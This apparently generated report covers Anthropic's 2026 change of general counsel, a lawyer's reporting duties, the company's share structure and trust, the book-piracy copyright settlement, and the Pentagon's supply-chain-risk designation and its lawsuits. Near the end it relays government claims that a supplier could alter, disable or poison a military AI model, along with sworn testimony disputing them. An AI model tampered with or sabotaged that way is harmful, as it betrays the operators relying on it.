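# Anthropic's Change of General Counsel in August 2026

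## What a general counsel does and how Anthropic is governed

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic promoted Elena Leichty from associate general counsel to general counsel, the lawyer who runs its legal department. Her predecessor, Jeffrey Bleich, became international special envoy, a new post for dealing with governments. Leichty had worked at the company since 2023, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*.

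### The office

A general counsel heads a company's in-house lawyers. Much of the work is giving advice before anything has gone wrong, such as whether a product can launch in a given country, what a contract with a large customer commits the company to, or how to answer a regulator's letter. The general counsel also runs litigation. In a big lawsuit, an outside firm usually writes the briefs and argues in court, but the general counsel picks the firm, agrees on the strategy, monitors the fees and recommends when to settle. The same office often handles compliance, the internal rules and checks that keep employees within the law, though some companies give it to a separate officer.

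Companies use the titles around the job differently. A deputy general counsel is usually second in command. An associate general counsel usually leads one area, such as employment or product law, and a company may have several. At many companies, "chief legal officer" is another name for the general counsel.

The jobs of chief legal officer and general counsel have been separate at Anthropic since August 2025. *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push* (2025) covers Bleich's hiring that month, and a spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that he reported to Brian Israel, the former general counsel, who had become chief legal officer. Israel wrote on LinkedIn that he was taking on a "broader range of responsibilities". Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich*, a conference biography, describes the general counsel as the person who leads the legal team. Neither description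 specifies how the two jobs divide the work, but the general counsel ranks below the chief legal officer, so Leichty's promotion did not make her Anthropic's most senior lawyer.

### Whom a company lawyer serves

The American Bar Association, the national association of US lawyers, publishes model rules of professional conduct, which each state adopts with its own changes. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer who works for an organization has the organization itself as the client, and it can act only through its directors, officers and employees. *Representing Organizations and Reporting Client Problems*, from the Texas Center for Legal Ethics, explains that the lawyer does not also represent those people unless the organization consents and no conflict of interest prevents it.

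In practice, it is easy to forget that a company's lawyer represents the company and not its executives, since executives hire the lawyer, give the instructions and set the pay. *Duties to Organizational Clients* (Simon, 2016) uses the term "Managerialist Fallacy" for the mistake of treating the client and its senior managers as the same.

The lawyer usually follows management's lead. Under the official comment to Ohio's version, *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.13*, decisions about policy and operations are not the lawyer's to make, even when they carry serious risk. At an AI company, a lawyer who thinks a planned model release is reckless but lawful can argue against it, but Rule 1.13 does not require the lawyer to go over the responsible executive's head.

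The duty of reporting up applies when a lawyer knows that someone in the organization is violating a legal obligation owed to the organization, or is breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to it. The duty also covers planned violations and unlawful refusals to act. The violation must relate to the lawyer's work for the organization and be likely to injure the organization substantially. The Florida Bar's *Rule 4-1.13* sets the same conditions. "Knows" means actual knowledge, but circumstances can prove it, and under the Ohio comment a lawyer cannot ignore the obvious.

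Suppose a company lawyer learns that a manager is about to send a regulator false test results. The lawyer would normally first ask the manager to correct them. If that fails, the lawyer must take the matter to someone higher, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the organization's interest does not require it. The final step is to take it to the highest authority that can act for the organization, which the D.C. Bar says is ordinarily the board of directors. A general counsel at Anthropic would presumably raise the matter with Israel and the chief executive before taking it to the board. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting must still make sure the board learns what happened.

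A lawyer is sometimes allowed, but never required, to disclose information outside the organization. Epstein Becker Green's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) reproduces the rule, which allows disclosure only if the highest authority has insisted on a clear violation of law or failed to deal with it in time, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the organization is reasonably certain. The lawyer may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. Lawyers may not use this permission to reveal what they learn while investigating an alleged violation for the organization or defending it against a claim, which excludes many of the lawyers likely to know the most.

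States differ on the wider permission. The D.C. Bar notes that the District of Columbia did not adopt it, and California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, does not grant it either. The test throughout is injury to the client. Model Rule 1.6 separately covers harm to the public, letting any lawyer reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The SEC has its own rules for lawyers who represent companies that sell shares to the public.

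### What stays confidential

Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose, in court or to an investigator, confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A company can hold the privilege too, and in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the US Supreme Court held that it can cover what ordinary employees, not just top executives, tell the company's lawyers.

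Emails with a general counsel are privileged only if they seek or give legal advice. If a product manager asks whether a plan to keep users' conversations for five years complies with privacy law, the question and the answer are privileged. If the manager asks whether customers would accept this, an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the reply, because that is a business question. General counsel regularly get both kinds of question, often in one message. To decide whether a communication is privileged, courts in the federal circuit that includes California look for its primary purpose. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the company cannot conceal how long it keeps conversations just because it told a lawyer.

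The company owns the privilege, and employees who misunderstand this can be harmed. When company lawyers interview staff about alleged wrongdoing, the lawyers owe confidentiality to the organization, and the comment in North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* says the interviews do not make the employees clients. If the board later decides to give the interview notes to prosecutors, the employee cannot stop it.

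### Who controls Anthropic

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. The company sells access to its Claude models to businesses, software developers and the public. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

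Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In a January announcement, Anthropic (2026) instead described its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI, but the charter's wording is what matters to a lawyer.

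Control of the company runs through five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
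| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single share decides almost everything that stockholders vote on, including the directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new stock cannot dilute this share. If most of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. After the share disappears, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. An outsider would then need more than one election to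 replace the board.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, before the listing. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote that its directors needed accountability and incentives to weigh the public purpose properly when a decision would reach far beyond Anthropic. The Trust has five seats. Trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it. Its lawyers called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. According to that article, the trustees could at first elect one of the five directors, and the number was due to rise in stages to three. They also received advance notice of certain major board actions.

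The Trust now elects four of the seven directors, a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, records that one of those four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The Trust's choices therefore filled only half of the occupied seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

The listing brought a further check on the Trust. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, describes a veto over one of the Trust's four board seats. If the Trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts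 as one because of the Trust's power over the board. The seat subject to the veto is the swing seat, because the founders have three seats and the Trust has three others. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, and the required share was to grow over time. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls this a "kill switch" and argues that Anthropic had good reason to want one. Its example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where, in the paper's account, guardians appointed to protect the company's mission harmed investors and set back the mission as well. The opposite worry is that guardians will give in to pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives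 the example of OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later under pressure from staff and investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees have not had a public test of that kind, so any estimate of their power in a real conflict is a guess.

### What this changes for its lawyers

At an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who spend money on the public good generally need to connect it to stockholders' long-run interest. Anthropic's directors do not. The founders' letter in the prospectus, in Vonk's summary, keeps open the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and gives the example of a model that Anthropic at first kept from wide release because of its hacking abilities. In making such a decision, the directors may count the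 benefit to humanity in its own right, but they must also consider the stockholders' interests.

Delaware's statute gives the directors wide discretion. A balancing decision meets their duties if it is informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director an interested party. This rule helps the founders, who each hold about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. Because the statute sets these conditions, the lawyers' advice is largely about how the board decides. They check whether the directors have seen the evidence on safety as well as the sales forecast, whether anyone taking part has a private interest in the outcome, and whether the minutes would persuade a judge that the board weighed all three interests. The same questions come up when the board wants to release a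 model over the objections of its safety staff.

Only stockholders can sue the board to enforce the balance. The statute gives no such right to the public, even though the charter names the public's benefit. Stockholders who sue must hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars, so listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Any sizeable fund could buy that many, which gave the company's lawyers many more possible plaintiffs to plan for.

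The balancing duty also affects how Rule 1.13 applies. An executive who hid a serious safety finding from the board would prevent the directors from making an informed decision, and might well be breaching a legal obligation to the company. A lawyer who knew of it would then have to consider reporting it to a higher authority in the company. If the directors considered the finding and lawfully went ahead, Rule 1.13 would require nothing more of the lawyer, however bad the decision seemed. The Trust is not an obvious next place to report. It can replace most of the directors, but it is not the lawyer's client, and a general counsel would ordinarily need the company's authority to bring a confidential matter to the trustees.

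## Building the legal department, 2022 to August 2025

### The first lawyers

Brian Israel became Anthropic's general counsel in 2022, when the company was about a year old and had not yet released Claude to the public. The year comes from *Brian Israel*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts. The profile gives no month and contains errors, such as listing a high school as the place where Israel earned his bachelor's degree, but other sources confirm most of the earlier jobs it lists.

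Most of those jobs were in international law. Israel describes his eight years as a lawyer at the US State Department in *Brian Israel, General Counsel, Planetary Resources*, a first-person account in The Legal 500, a legal directory. He spent the first couple of years on arbitration for American investors in disputes with foreign governments, then worked on technology and environmental matters, including outer space and the Arctic. He also represented the US on the United Nations subcommittee that deals with space law. In 2017 he became the first general counsel of Planetary Resources, an asteroid mining company.

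A lawyer for an asteroid miner has little settled law to apply, since the main space treaty dates from 1967. Israel's article *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* argues that once agreement forms on how the treaty covers a new activity, that agreement becomes part of the law. The Org also lists him as co-founder of ConsenSys Space in 2018, lecturer at Berkeley's law school in 2019, and associate general counsel for international law at NASA in 2020. In 2021 he founded Domaine Labs, which offers courses for lawyers who work on new technology.

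Israel told The Legal 500 that a technology company's general counsel must understand the engineering well enough to speed research up, and that lawyers too easily become so cautious that they stifle it. At Planetary Resources he saved money by drafting some patent applications himself and having the company's programmers automate the handling of confidentiality agreements. He reserved large law firms for work such as funding rounds. All of this concerned a small space startup, so it is only weak evidence of how he later ran Anthropic's department.

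Janel Thamkul, a deputy general counsel, worked under him. According to *Janel Thamkul*, a Stanford Law School conference biography, she previously led the lawyers who advised Google's AI researchers on new products. Before Google, she handled copyright and product liability lawsuits at the firm Farella Braun + Martel. A biography from the software trade association SIIA lists her responsibilities at Anthropic as AI development, commercial deals, product launches, regulation, litigation, privacy and intellectual property, which a larger company might divide among several deputies. Neither biography gives the date she joined Anthropic. Leichty arrived in 2023.

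### A second post at the top

Bloomberg Law reported Bleich's hiring on August 22, 2025, while Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion. Israel, now chief legal officer, wrote that the two would build out the legal team together. *Jeffrey Bleich*, an unsigned web profile, describes a wider recruiting drive at the time, which drew people from OpenAI, Meta, BlackRock and Apple.

Bleich was a litigator, while Israel had worked mostly on treaties and transactions. Stanford Law School's biography of Bleich describes more than 30 years of high-stakes lawsuits over new technologies, cybersecurity and international disputes. He began as a law clerk to three judges, including Chief Justice William Rehnquist at the US Supreme Court, and later became a partner at two large firms, Munger, Tolles & Olson and Dentons. He was also president of the California State Bar, special counsel to President Obama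 and US ambassador to Australia. He chaired the board of the California utility PG&E during its bankruptcy in 2019 and 2020.

The Stanford biography gives no dates for most of these posts. The unsigned profile puts the Supreme Court clerkship in 1990–91, the State Bar presidency in 2007–08 and the ambassadorship in 2009–13. If those dates are right, the White House job lasted less than a year, because Obama took office in January 2009.

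Bleich's last major corporate post before Anthropic was chief legal officer of Cruise, a self-driving car company. The unsigned profile lists him there from 2020 to 2025, but the end date is doubtful. Stanford's biography says he was recently a visiting scholar there, so he may have left Cruise well before Anthropic hired him. In a November 2025 *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Frazier and Bleich, 2025), he discussed how the work on self-driving cars had prepared him for unsettled questions in AI law.

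### How Anthropic got its books

When Anthropic hired Bleich, it was close to a trial that could have cost it more than the $10 billion it was trying to raise. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued the company in August 2024 for copying their books without permission.

Judge William Alsup described the copying in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but it wanted to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog".

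The company later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", in the words of an internal document, but it kept the books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey's team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Mann's two downloads came before Israel joined. The PiLiMi download happened the year Israel joined, but without knowing which came first, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic had a general counsel to ask. Alsup did not identify who raised the legal concerns.

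### The fair use ruling

Anthropic's lawyers at first planned to ask Alsup to dismiss the case, but instead sought an early ruling on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The lawyers got permission to raise fair use before Alsup decided whether the three authors could sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners. A complete win at that stage would have ended most of the case while it was still small.

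Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train its models, and that this purpose excused every step. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a separate use. On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup agreed with the authors on that point and ruled on each kind of copy separately. Each side won about half of the case.

Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He compared it to a person reading many books and then writing something new, and noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. The plaintiffs argued that AI models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also ruled that copyright did not entitle them to a market in licenses for AI training, even if one could develop.

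Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each paper copy, destroyed it and kept one digital copy in its place, so the number of copies did not grow.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, and he found that all four factors counted against it. Anthropic had kept books that it had decided never to train on, so he could not treat the library as just a step in training. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when the book was for sale, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. He did not need to decide that question. Buying a copy later would not remove Anthropic's liability, though it might reduce the damages. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies.

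Anthropic caused some of the damage itself. At the hearing, its lawyer conceded that a research purpose does not entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they like, because that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup quoted the remark against the company. Anthropic had also given the authors a spreadsheet showing what was in its training data, then taken it back in April 2025. Lawyers usually do this when they think they have handed over a privileged document by mistake. Alsup held the resulting gaps in the evidence against Anthropic because it was the party asking for judgment without a trial.

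### From six books to 482,460

The three named authors had only six pirated books in the case between them. US copyright law lets an owner who registered a work in time claim statutory damages, a sum within a fixed range for each work, without proving financial loss. The maximum is $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, so Anthropic could have owed at most $900,000 on those six books.

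Later that summer Alsup certified a class, which allowed the three to sue for everyone in the same position. The class covered books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but not Books3. Each book needed a standard identification number and a copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced some seven million files to 482,460 works on the final list.

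The total exposure follows from multiplying that number by the amounts the Copyright Act allows:

| Damages per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
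| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

An award at the low end of the range was unlikely, because Anthropic could hardly claim innocence when its co-founder knew that LibGen was a pirate site. The high end was also unlikely. Courts have warned that enormous statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process, so a $72 billion verdict might not have survived an appeal. But an average award of $21,000 a work, far below the maximum, would have passed $10 billion, and the jury would have heard the evidence on willfulness, including Amodei's remark about the "slog".

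The settlement equals about 2% of the theoretical maximum and four times the minimum of $750 per work, which is also the most common award in copyright cases. Anthropic therefore paid well above the typical award to remove a small chance of a ruinous one. Buying one copy of every listed work would have cost far less, under $10 million at an average price of about $20 per book. That average comes from Deven Desai, a Georgia Tech professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

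### The settlement and Bleich's arrival

Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the class certification, and both sides had finished their written arguments when they signed a settlement term sheet in August 2025. *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement Jan 15 2026* (2026), a joint filing, dates the settlement announcement to August 26, shortly before the end of the period for gathering facts. That was four days after Bloomberg Law reported Bleich's hiring.

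Bloomberg Law gave no starting date for Bleich, so he may not yet have been in the job when the parties signed. The downloads, the filing of the lawsuit, the decision to seek an early fair use ruling, the ruling and the class certification all came before he arrived. Israel was general counsel from the start of the lawsuit through class certification. Bleich held the post when Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) announced the price on September 5, and throughout the approval process.

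AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) dates preliminary approval to September 25, 2025. Alsup then moved to inactive status, and the case went to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approved the deal on July 20, 2026. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. The owners of only 1,802 works had opted out in time to keep their right to sue separately.

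Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the listed books. In return, the owners gave up their claims over past downloading and training. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and over any conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Owners of pirated books not on the list keep all their claims. Without a timely registration, however, they generally cannot get statutory damages, and few would sue to recover the price of one book.

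Anthropic also stated in the settlement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of its "commercially released" models. Alsup had found that the company used portions of both to train some models, so both statements can be true only if those models were never commercially released.

The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Anthropic can cite the ruling to support its position, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

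### Payments so far

The authors' lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund and then for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. She cut the fee to about $101.5 million, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated there that this would leave about $3,127 for each claimed work.

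For most books still under contract, the author and the publisher split that sum equally. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. Textbook authors may receive much less. The Authors Guild warns in *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) that many educational publishers want to divide the money by royalty rate, which would leave an author on a 10% royalty with 10% of the award.

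Anthropic is paying into the fund in four deposits. The first two total $600 million. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, cites a report from the authors' lawyers that records a third deposit, of $450 million, on August 19, 2026. The company should therefore have paid $1.05 billion by now, or 70% of the total. The last $450 million was due by September 25, 2027, but the stock market listing brought the deadline forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has 30 days to pay, which puts the new deadline in the second half of December 2026.

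Owners are receiving their money in the same proportion. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website scheduled a first installment of about 70% for the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on November 28 that payments had started, at $2,203.56 a work. Owners who disagree about how to split a work's payment must wait for a later round to receive it.

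Three appeals followed the final approval. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and the third came from a class member who objected to the deal itself, including its exclusion of unregistered books. The payments went ahead, so the third appeal apparently did not block them.

### The remaining copyright suits

Some owners who opted out have sued Anthropic and other AI companies, seeking jury awards of up to $150,000 per work. Anthropic asked the court in March 2026 to separate the claims against it from the rest, and said it would then try to combine them with Bartz, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). By July, the group of plaintiffs had grown to about 100 authors and publishers. Even if every owner who opted out in time won the maximum, Anthropic would owe about $270 million for their 1,802 works, less than a fifth of the settlement.

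The music publishers are asking for much more. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reported that a second suit from Universal, Concord and others, seeking over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs, was still under way in June 2026. Their earlier suit over lyrics and Reddit's suit over its users' posts were both pending when Anthropic settled with the authors.

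## Bleich's year as general counsel, August 2025 to August 2026

Bleich took over copyright suits about things Anthropic had done years earlier, but two disputes with the US government over models Anthropic was then selling dominated his year. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to shut Anthropic out of military work because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models so tightly that the company switched them off for every customer.

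### Two limits on military use

Anthropic and the military were on good terms when Bleich arrived. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which later decided one of the lawsuits, recounts their history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

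The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

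In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. On surveillance, it said AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to.

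Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts on January 9. He met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Anthropic's lawyers later made effective use of the contradiction between treating the company as a danger to the military and treating it as indispensable.

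Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Defense Department, got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from buying a Claude subscription. It also applied to Amazon and Google, which both hold Anthropic stock and sell cloud services to the military.

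The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. Michael argued in the memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so a hostile supplier could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. As evidence of hostility, he cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

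Michael later explained what he meant by an approval role. He said that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. This was probably the department's strongest point, since no commander wants to phone a supplier during an operation. Heck denied under oath that Anthropic had ever wanted a say in operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a clause Anthropic had offered that disclaimed "any right to control or veto" lawful military decisions. An offer to grant exceptions is also a concession, because the limits would otherwise have been absolute.

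On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic about its latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. In his memo two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). One rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and a company must file within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's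 order and Hegseth's post. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Warning to the company | None | Notice and a chance to respond, unless urgent |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
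| Position in November 2026 | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, rehearing request pending |

Lawfare, a site on national security law, called procedure the key difference, because the 2018 act ordinarily gives a company 30 days' notice. Hegseth avoided the wait by declaring the matter urgent. Section 4713's definition also helps the government because it does not require an adversary, whereas under section 3252 the government had to treat Anthropic as an adversary of the United States.

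In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the department conceded that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work. It also conceded that they could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the project.

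### The first rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The department did not have to buy Claude and could move to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

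The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled on April 8 that the section 4713 designation would stay in force while it considered the case. In an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that they also wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was chilling its speech. The court did give Anthropic an expedited schedule, with argument on May 19.

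For the rest of the spring, the Pentagon could exclude Claude while other agencies could use it, and some were keen to. On April 7 Anthropic announced a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy Mythos.

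At the May argument, Anthropic's outside lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that the department had a legal duty to try something milder first and that the government could simply not buy Claude if it was unsuitable, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson agreed with much of this. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

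Anthropic's evidence was that it could not touch a model once the military had installed it. But Katsas said the military would need a new model within months, and "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today." A buyer who depends on a supplier for every upgrade has to trust the supplier, however secure the current version is. This is the government's strongest argument in either case, and it does not require proof that Anthropic misbehaved.

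### The California judgment

Lin ruled on August 27, the same month that Leichty replaced Bleich. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts. Anthropic won nearly all of the case.

Lin's central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that negotiating a contract is not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been publicly debating how far the government should use AI, which was a matter of public concern regardless of the contract that had started the debate. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. The evidence of motive was unusually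 direct, because Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post and, in his memo, Michael had cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason for the higher risk.

The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the penalties came only when it refused the terms. Lin was not persuaded, since the department had accepted the same two limits for two years while granting Anthropic clearances and praising its work. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government also argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if Anthropic's speech were the problem. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that the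 government was punishing Anthropic publicly while separately seeking a private deal.

The timing alone cannot settle this, because Anthropic refused the terms and published its reasons on the same day. The wording of the posts and the memo matters more. If Hegseth had quietly signed a determination that mentioned only the contract terms, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

The memo's main technical claim also did not hold up. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that a model on a military system is a fixed copy that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down. He said an upgrade means replacing the whole model, after the department and its cloud providers have tested the new one. The government offered no contrary evidence. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or cut it off before or during an operation. His next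 declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future model before delivering it.

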